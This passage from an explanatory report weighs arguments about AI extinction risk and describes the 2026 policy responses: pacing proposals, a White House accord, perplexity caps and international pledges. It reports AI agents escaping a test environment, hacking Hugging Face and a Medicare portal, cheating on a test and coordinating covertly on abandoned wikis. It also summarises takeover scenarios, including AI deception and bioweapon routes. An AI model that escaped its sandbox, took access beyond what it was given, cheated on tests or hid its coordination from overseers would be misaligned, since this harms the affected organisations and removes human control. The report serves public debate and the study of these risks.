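Pinker also objects that stories of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that the two go together in people because natural selection is competitive. In his view, intelligence itself is only the ability to find means to an end, and does not determine what the end is.

The reply that AI systems have no wish to dominate is a good answer to films in which robots resent their makers, but a poor one to the third step of the argument for existential risk, in which a system gathers resources and avoids being switched off because both help with almost any goal. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a small example. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes a swarm of agents that hacked companies to cheat on a test. The agents didn't need a wish to dominate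 to do this. But cheating on a test is very different from resisting correction, so the attack supports only part of that step.

Pinker singles out the paperclip maximiser as preposterous. In this thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up everything on Earth, including people, as raw material. Pinker objects that it assumes a system would pursue one goal and ignore everything else. In *Enlightenment Now* he added that the machine would have to be brilliant enough to rearrange matter at will but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. He wrote that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence.

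The reply to Pinker is that a system can understand what people meant without having learned to want it. A tax lawyer usually knows what the legislature intended and looks for the gap in the wording anyway. Pinker is probably right that a superintelligence wouldn't misunderstand its instructions, but Carlsmith and Yudkowsky are worried about one that understands them and does something else. Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, has little patience with talk of extinction but accepts that AI agents often "cheat" because their makers can't foresee how they will go about a task.

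Coxon wrote almost nothing about why an AI would have the wrong goals, so readers who know only his posts, and not the detailed accounts, can't tell whether Pinker has answered him.

Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces Pinker's broader complaint about the detailed accounts, which is that people start with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". The economist Tyler Cowen, who runs the blog, called this harsh but close to his own view. Each extra assumption does make the conclusion less likely, which is a serious problem for anyone who calls extinction nearly certain. But Carlsmith had already allowed for this by multiplying the probabilities of his steps. Six doubtful steps produce a low probability, not zero, and that is enough to support the claim that AI "could" cause extinction.

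### Will people stay in control?

Pinker thinks the way to deal with AI is careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, legal liability and human control. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, but thinks doomsday scenarios don't help with any of them. In 2018 he found it absurd to think that people smart enough to build an all-powerful machine would put it in charge without testing it first.

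IT Home reports that Pinker has also conceded that he did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. He finds it ironic that many of the people driving the race to release them came from the community that had warned about it. This concession weakens his position more than the one about language models, because his case for staying calm relied on engineers being careful.

Pinker's position is also closer to Alexander's than their tone suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody written in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) observes that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulating, and that neither wants to ban it.

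Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case for human control in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and separate three things that people tend to treat as one: building a capable model, making useful products from it, and getting organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is the slowest because people have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little for decades, until they redesigned their factories around the motors. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, rules and caution slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform society over decades, which would leave time to notice and fix problems.

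They also doubt that anyone will have to work out how to control a superintelligence all at once. Engineers already manage systems they don't fully trust by giving each program only the access it needs, monitoring what it does, and installing the equivalent of circuit breakers. The paperclip machine could do great damage only if somebody put it in charge of something important before it had worked reliably on smaller jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient to failures of every kind, instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

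The critics' prediction about adoption looks right so far. According to Axios, a typical manager in September 2026 used AI for emails and was mildly impressed, although models were already solving famous problems in mathematics.

The critics' account of control has held up worse. They expect companies to extend an AI's access as it earns their trust, but this doesn't cover a system that takes access without permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of their test environment and got into Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* mentions reports that the agents also communicated with each other on abandoned wikis and websites.

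Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a test environment that an agent can escape is an ordinary security failure, which ordinary security can fix. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, takes this view of another OpenAI agent, which breached a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Korman calls the danger mundane and thinks the labs make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". This view will look right if the labs fix the holes and the break-ins stop, but not if the agents keep finding new holes as they become more capable.

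Slow adoption protects people only if AI has to spread through the economy before it becomes dangerous. A lab that uses AI to do AI research builds the model, makes the product and adopts it all at once, so the usual delays are shortest there. According to Noahpinion, Dario Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack and the possibility that AI will soon improve itself without human help as his two reasons for wanting to slow down in September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that even a self-improving system needs power over the physical world before it can hurt many people, which leaves the question of how it would get that power.

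### How would it kill everyone?

Marcus grants, for the sake of argument, that machines are trying to take over, that they are superintelligent, and that nobody can unplug them. Someone would still have to explain how this leads to the death of every human being, and he has never seen any of the warners do so with "nuance and sophistication". He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book made the best attempt and praises it as a call to take AI risk seriously, but he finds its account of how humanity dies weak. He also complains that the warners underrate human beings and know nothing about how war works, even though they are imagining a war between humans and machines.

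Gary Marcus rejects the extinction claim but still considers AI dangerous. In 2023 he signed the pause letter but not the 22-word statement, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that he expects AI to cause deaths and does not think companies can regulate themselves.

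The RAND Corporation's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) uses three scenarios to test the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out for AI to wipe them out. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, explained the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

| Route | What stands in the way | Could it kill everyone? |
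| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | There are too few warheads to hit everybody or to ruin all the world's farmland | Very unlikely |
| Engineered diseases | Some people always survive; at 99.99% lethality, over 800,000 would | Possibly, if the AI combined several diseases and then killed the isolated survivors |
| Deliberately heating the planet | Ordinary warming leaves habitable places; the AI would need a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases, made without anyone stopping it | Possibly |

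The RAND researchers could neither show that AI would be able to cause extinction nor rule it out. In every scenario the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, the ability to deceive people or win their help, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it died. Getting all four would take time, which would give people a chance to notice. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Vermeer thinks extinction is highly unlikely but worth planning for, and that he doesn't want to shut down AI research. The Sociable adds that an AI could still cause considerable devastation if people gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

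AI might not have to aim at human extinction to cause it. People have wiped out many species without meaning to, mostly by taking the land those species lived on.

The AI in the "race" ending of AI 2027 kills people for roughly that reason, because they are in the way. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes this ending with open disbelief. The AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the people left in bunkers and submarines. The story is lurid, but it meets RAND's conditions fairly well, since the AI can run without people, uses several diseases at once, and goes after the survivors. Marcus is therefore not quite fair to suggest that nobody has thought about it. But the story assumes that people had already let the AI take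 over much of the economy, the step that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt most.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people can predict extinction without knowing how it would happen. A beginner playing chess against the best computer program can predict that the program will win, but not which moves it will make, because anyone who could predict those would play as well as the program. They also argue that a superintelligence would probably use methods that people don't yet know about, and they compare people to an Aztec soldier who could not have guessed what a gun would do.

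The chess comparison assumes part of what it is supposed to prove. Both players start with the same pieces and can see the whole board. A program left with a king and two pawns would lose to a beginner who had all his pieces. Humanity starts with eight billion people, all the armies and all the power stations, so the outcome depends on how much the AI could acquire before anyone stopped it. The few hundred Spaniards who defeated the Aztecs were helped by smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies as well as by guns.

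Hanania put the warners' case more simply: "Only one way of killing or threatening to kill humanity has to work." That is a good point, but its force depends on whether the routes are independent. Ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance of working, would give a 40% chance that at least one works. But the routes to extinction share the conditions that RAND listed. If there is only a 10% chance that an AI could stay hidden long enough and manage without people, the chance that any of the ten works falls to about 4%. Critics can therefore argue that the danger is much smaller without examining every route, by showing that one of the shared conditions is hard to meet.

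Hanania's word "threatening" also matters, because an AI that could credibly threaten to release a plague might never have to do it. Marcus and RAND ask whether everyone would die, but an existential catastrophe also includes a future in which people survive with no real say in what happens. An event that left 800,000 people alive would refute the claim that everyone dies, but it could still be an existential catastrophe.

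RAND's finding is compatible with the 22-word statement and with "AI could kill everyone". It is much harder to reconcile with the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though Yudkowsky and Soares could object that RAND studied methods humans already understand.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* replaces "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and asks which sounds more plausible. An AI that can design a deadly virus can also help to design a vaccine against it, and AI might help with asteroids and climate change. These benefits are a good reason not to give up AI altogether. But a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject billions of people with it, so AI may not help attack and defence equally. The argument also assumes that the AI is doing what people want, which is what the two sides disagree about.

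### By 2030

The date is the easiest part of Coxon's message to attack. Marcus disputes it in the title of his reply, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, which addresses the CNN presenter who had interviewed Coxon. He accepts that superintelligence will probably arrive eventually, but thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon. RAND's scenarios support him on the timing, because a plan that depends on secretly making hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas would be difficult to finish in four years.

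Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further and told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. Tom's Hardware presents this as a response to Evan Hubinger, but Hubinger's estimate was for the next decade, so someone could accept both claims. Huang's figure also needs as much support as any other, and in the remarks Tom's Hardware quotes, he offered only a guess that the people raising the alarm had "ulterior reasons".

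Pinker noted in late November 2026 that 2027 was about six weeks away. The AI 2027 authors had considered that year the most likely when they published, though their median estimates were somewhat later. If 2027 passes quietly, that will be evidence that they are poor judges of timing, but much weaker evidence about what happens in 2040.

### What a guessed probability means

Josh Marshall objects to putting any number on the risk of extinction. He describes AI researchers comparing estimates as if they were personality types, with one an under-10% guy, another an over-10% guy and a third at 50%, and asks where the figures come from. He traces the habit to venture capital, where investors back ten improbable plans because one might pay off, and so get used to talking confidently about remote possibilities. He calls extinction "a very real risk" but a "wildly unhelpful prism", because it makes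 lesser disasters look trivial. He would rather people thought about an AI taking over the Pacific Northwest's electricity grid and locking everybody out.

Pinker calls the odds of extinction "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes. Alexander's estimates give him some support, since they have been one in five, between 25% and 30%, and one in three in different places. Pinker also points out that Alexander's figure makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination, based on betting-market odds. But the nomination is a single event too, and Pinker seems willing to use its odds. A better distinction between the two forecasts is that parties choose a candidate every four years, and traders who misjudge the outcome lose money.

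The standard defence of such numbers goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who in the 1920s and 1930s treated probability as a person's degree of belief, measured by the bets they would accept. These beliefs still have to obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance should be willing to pay 60p for each of two tickets, one that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend £1.20 and are certain to get back only £1.

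Bets on extinction are hard to arrange because nobody would be left to collect if it happened. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got around this by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

This defence shows that a personal probability can be meaningful, but not that it is accurate. Hubinger's 10% and Huang's 0% are both consistent with the rules of probability. The usual test of accuracy is to check whether about a tenth of the events a forecaster gave a 10% chance actually happened, and nobody can do that with extinctions. So Marshall is still right to ask where the figures come from.

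The best reply to him is that governments have to decide anyway, and doing nothing also implies a judgement about the odds. Suppose a $10 billion programme would halve the risk of extinction, and a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. The programme is then worth its cost if the risk is greater than about one in 400,000. Somebody who can't choose between 1% and 20% can still be confident that the risk is above that level. But this reasoning would justify nearly any expense for nearly any imaginable catastrophe. It works best for cheap measures, and it is a poor basis for banning a technology that might also save many lives.

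Amodei has quoted a figure himself but now resists giving one. He told CNN that a fixed percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice" when it depends on what people do, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. He thinks the risk is very low on the right path and higher on the wrong one. Probabilities can express this difference. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% on a careful path and 50% on a reckless one, and people had a four in five chance of taking the careful one, the overall risk would be about 11%. The two separate figures are more useful than the 11% because they show how much depends on the choice, but short messages about p(doom) don't include them.

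### Who counts as an expert?

Clement Delangue compares asking people who build AI about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. The objection is serious because these people know how AI works, but killing everyone would also involve diseases, weapons, economies and governments. Marcus doubts lab employees for a similar reason, and Marshall agrees that most of the insiders predicting extinction know very little about the areas where they expect it to begin.

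The linguist Emily Bender makes a related complaint, that journalists are deciding who the experts are. Ball reports that she regrets "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Journalists readily believe people in the industry, whether they are excited or afraid, but ignore critics or put them in the "sceptics box". When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god." It would have been better to ask which steps of the argument Hinton was judging as a computer scientist and which as a worried citizen.

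Alexander replies that the fear extends beyond the companies. Among the 1,580 mostly academic researchers in the December 2024 survey, 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority than it did. This answers Bender well, because it shows that journalists didn't create the concern by interviewing the wrong people. It answers Delangue and Marcus less well, since an academic who studies neural networks may know no more about epidemics than Coxon does.

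The objection also applies to the critics. Pinker is a psychologist, Marcus is a cognitive scientist, and Delangue runs a company that hosts AI models. None of them is an expert on pandemics or war either, and Pinker's predictions about language models were worse than those of Alexander, who trained as a psychiatrist.

Different steps of the argument need different experts. AI researchers can best judge whether systems will outperform humans and whether training gives them the goals their makers intended. Economists and historians of technology know more about how fast organisations adopt new tools. Biologists and disaster planners can best judge whether a plague could kill everyone. RAND's researchers, for example, studied that question and could not rule it out.

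## What governments and companies did with the messages

Legislators and chief executives had to make decisions about AI even though the debate over extinction may not be settled for decades. Almost all of them took only the part of a warning they could use. A few of those parts became rules, but most got no further than a bill or a speech.

### From Bletchley to "AI opportunity"

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the 22-word statement to the European Parliament in September 2023, within months of its publication. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in a speech on 26 October, adding that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over the risk. The following week he hosted the Bletchley Park summit, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. The signatories agreed that the most capable models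 could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the text does not use the word "extinction".

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made part of the warning a rule by requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Its definition of a dangerous model included models that could evade human control through deception, which is close to the third step of the argument for existential risk. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test new models.

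President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. Three weeks later, JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June. Both institutes continued to test models under their new names.

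### Congress after Coxon

Jacob Coxon's thread of 8 September 2026 got a much faster response in Congress. Within about 48 hours, Lichtenberg writes, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". According to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, Cruz said on the talk show *The View* that he had read the whole thread. He recalled asking Elon Musk for the odds that AI would destroy humanity and being told "10-20%". This was a change of tone for Cruz, who had led the Senate effort in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. In the remarks quoted in that article, though, he discussed the danger but not Coxon's accusation that two named companies were behaving irresponsibly.

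Coxon had mentioned only a possible temporary ban. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, went further, saying that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill "to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, already had a bill with a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, that would make developers build a "kill switch" into their AI systems. He called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for passing it. Casar and Sanders had also been working on their ban before Coxon resigned, according to Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*. The post gave these politicians a reason to hurry, but they had already chosen their remedies. Lieu's bill deals with only part of the problem, because a kill switch works best on a system that stays where its makers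 put it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not stayed where theirs put them.

Forlini criticized Coxon for offering little to act on. Coxon had named no project to shut down, no executive who should resign and no new law, and he had published no emails or screenshots. Forlini thought this was "more likely to create anxiety than change". The criticism overlooks the temporary ban, but Forlini is right about the evidence, because a regulator can't do much with a report that colleagues are privately afraid. Three weeks later, The New York Times published more useful evidence, reporting that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

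A vague alarm is politically useful because people who favor different remedies can all respond to it. Moran wanted "prudent policymaking", the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress, and the Arizona Democrat Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the post with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. A bill usually needs the support of 60 senators to reach a vote.

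Solender's article describes a Congress at the "concepts of a plan" stage, although the headline says it is "gripped by AI panic". Dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for action. The Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House had four working days left before the November elections. Many Democrats spoke of AI as something to tackle in 2027. One senior Democrat, who asked not to be named, said of Coxon "I think he's wrong" and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility, but still wanted a committee on AI. Vaughan had feared in 2017 that crude messages would damage credibility in this way.

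### Trump and the race with China

Trump dismissed the extinction warnings within three days. His priority was staying ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Hagstrom's *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that he then said AI would do "more good than bad". He also said the country already had guardrails and that China would benefit if people came to doubt the technology.

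People who warn of existential risk cite competition between countries as one reason the danger is hard to avoid. Trump cited that competition as a reason to go faster and left out the danger. Winning the race is only worth something if the winner controls what it has built. If the first superintelligence escaped its makers, their nationality would matter very little. So the point about China doesn't show that the warnings are wrong, but it is a much better objection to one proposed remedy, a pause that only Americans observe.

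China's state-run *Global Times* also criticized Dario Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, calling it an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto's newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### A request for tools becomes a call to slow down

Amodei's proposal grew out of Pacing the Frontier (2026), a letter published on 28 July. In it, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They warned that progress might outrun people's ability "to understand or control the resulting systems", but did not mention extinction.

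thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this was deliberate and clever. Employees could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk, and without agreeing that it was time to slow down. The Center for AI Safety had attracted a wide range of people in 2023 by naming extinction and leaving out the remedy. The employees did so by naming a remedy and leaving out extinction.

Headlines dropped the employees' careful wording. ABC13 Houston's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported a demand that some signatories supported but that was not in the statement they all signed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage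 risks*.

Six weeks later, the headline had come true of at least one signatory. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He was worried about AI that helps build its successors and about the attack on Hugging Face. He gave the example of a swarm of agents that might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This disaster is much smaller than Coxon's, but it could happen sooner and is easy to understand without a theory of superintelligence.

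Amodei also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious extent. Studying them to make later models safe, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, but said that "pacing" did not mean halting.

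His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company with nearly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors work inside some banks. Anthropic promised to do this even if no other company did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He did not want China to overtake the United States in the meantime. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China.

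Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were also supportive, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. Musk, unlike Amodei, had signed the 2023 pause letter.

### Should each lab set its own pace?

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed three days later. Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he wrote that every lab already had "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely. Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it more secure, without asking its rivals to do the same. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, described his position as close to that of Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had said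 that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

Zuckerberg argued that the labs can be trusted because customers prefer AI that does what they want and courts will make companies pay for the harm their models do. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) quotes his prediction that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". The prediction is plausible for faults that customers can see, such as an agent that books the wrong flight. But the argument for existential risk is about a system that behaves well until people can no longer stop it, and customers would still buy such a system.

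Liability has a similar gap, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of doing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company expects to lose only 1% of its value, or $10 billion. Its incentive to avoid the damage is a hundredth of what it should be, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue it. Payment can also come late. A few weeks earlier, Meta had agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children.

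The legal case against coordination is stronger. American antitrust law usually treats competitors who agree to hold back a product as a cartel, so Amodei asked the government for permission. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. Altman thought the labs could start on shared safety standards without waiting for an exemption.

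Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial pressure was driving companies towards disaster but objected to letting Amodei manage the remedy. Anthropic was ahead when he proposed slowing down, and a slowdown tends to favour the leader. Karpf granted that the concern might be genuine, but argued that in that case someone other than the companies should set the pace.

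### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Each company promised internal controls on what its models can do, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the signatories agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", a position very close to the one Zuckerberg had been arguing for.

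Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the companies acknowledged that it might one day "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "a start" and reports that David Sacks credits Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility. Amodei got a weaker form of the outside checking he had wanted, since visiting auditors see less than evaluators who work at a company every day.

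Trump also signed a binding order that day, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The term had meant AI far beyond present systems, the kind of AI that Sanders wanted to ban. In official American usage it now covers even simple systems such as spam filters, which will make it harder to discuss a ban on superintelligence without confusion.

According to a Reuters report that Basu cites, Anthropic's leaked investor prospectus described how the company could reach a value above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

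### A limit measured in perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor their models well enough (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. They wanted an evolving cap on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards at each stage, and wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control (quoted in People Matters, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*).

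Altman and Brockman thought that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Their worry differs from Coxon's because it doesn't depend on the machine having the wrong goals. They said little about how anyone would die.

They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, testers look at the probability the model gave to each word that came next. If those probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three words, their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, as though the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

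Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Pachocki conceded that labs' figures would be hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

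Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he thought the measure missed much of what makes models capable and was easy to game. He also expected a cap on it to push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results instead of training it to predict text. This is his most serious objection, because rewarding results is how a model comes to pursue a flawed measure of what people want. A badly chosen limit might therefore encourage the training that most worries people concerned about alignment.

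Hours before Altman and Brockman's text appeared, Amodei had published a second part to his essay, in which he asked for a law.

| Proposal or pledge | What companies would do | Who would check | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet; governments would develop tools for pacing AI | Not stated | A request to the US government |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Slow the growth of capabilities | Outside evaluators working inside each company | Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators |
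| White House accord, September | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | An outside auditor for each company | Signed, but voluntary |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Respect a cap on capability that rises in stages | Not stated | A proposal to other labs |
| Amodei's second essay, November | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor | Public agencies or licensed testers, with power to block a model | A proposal for a law |

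The companies slowed down a little on their own. OpenAI paused training of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The shorter of the two delays that Amodei thought could make a real difference was about a year.

### London, the United Nations and Paris

Governments outside the US were more willing to talk about losing control of AI. The EU called for global rules the week Coxon resigned (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). In Britain, a former Treasury minister wanted a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP wanted to ban the development of "out-of-control" models.

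In a speech on 30 November, published by his office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI might soon start to improve itself without human direction, and asked countries to agree that people must always stay in control. When Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, it will seek a "Manchester Compact" on this, covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee, which he will chair. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for an AI bill, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles first. International agreement could take a long time, and Britain could require independent checks at home without it.

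A week earlier, UN secretary-general António Guterres had called for a global framework on AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He has no power to hold governments to that deadline.

Only the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, collected signatures. Six countries and ten companies signed, including Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to warn each other about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", which each company can judge for itself. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign, though both had signed at Bletchley in 2023,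 when the danger was more speculative.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 22-word statement, released another short message. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that the company had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Steven Pinker among the signatories. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within six days.

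Tegmark and Pinker both signed the sentence calling Anthropic unsafe, though they disagree about extinction. People can agree with that sentence because they think nobody can build superintelligence safely, or because they want companies to have proper oversight, even if they find the doomsday talk silly. Accelerationists signed as well, perhaps because they dislike a company that keeps asking for regulation. The long list of names is therefore good evidence that Anthropic has many kinds of critic, but poor evidence of what they think is wrong with it. The wording could also mislead readers into thinking that Anthropic's rivals are safer, which few of the safety researchers who signed are likely to believe.

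A group that campaigns on extinction risk attacked Anthropic the day before the company sold shares to the public. The timing is some evidence against the view that extinction warnings are advertising for Anthropic.

Amodei had already given Anthropic's general defence in his September essay. He argued that if careful companies refuse to build AI, authoritarian governments will have it instead, so Anthropic tries to build it carefully and make its rivals compete on safety. He now also thinks the labs should slow down together. That is consistent with dropping a promise to pause alone, if pausing alone would only give the lead to someone less careful. But it makes Anthropic's caution depend on an agreement with its competitors, which they had not reached by early December.
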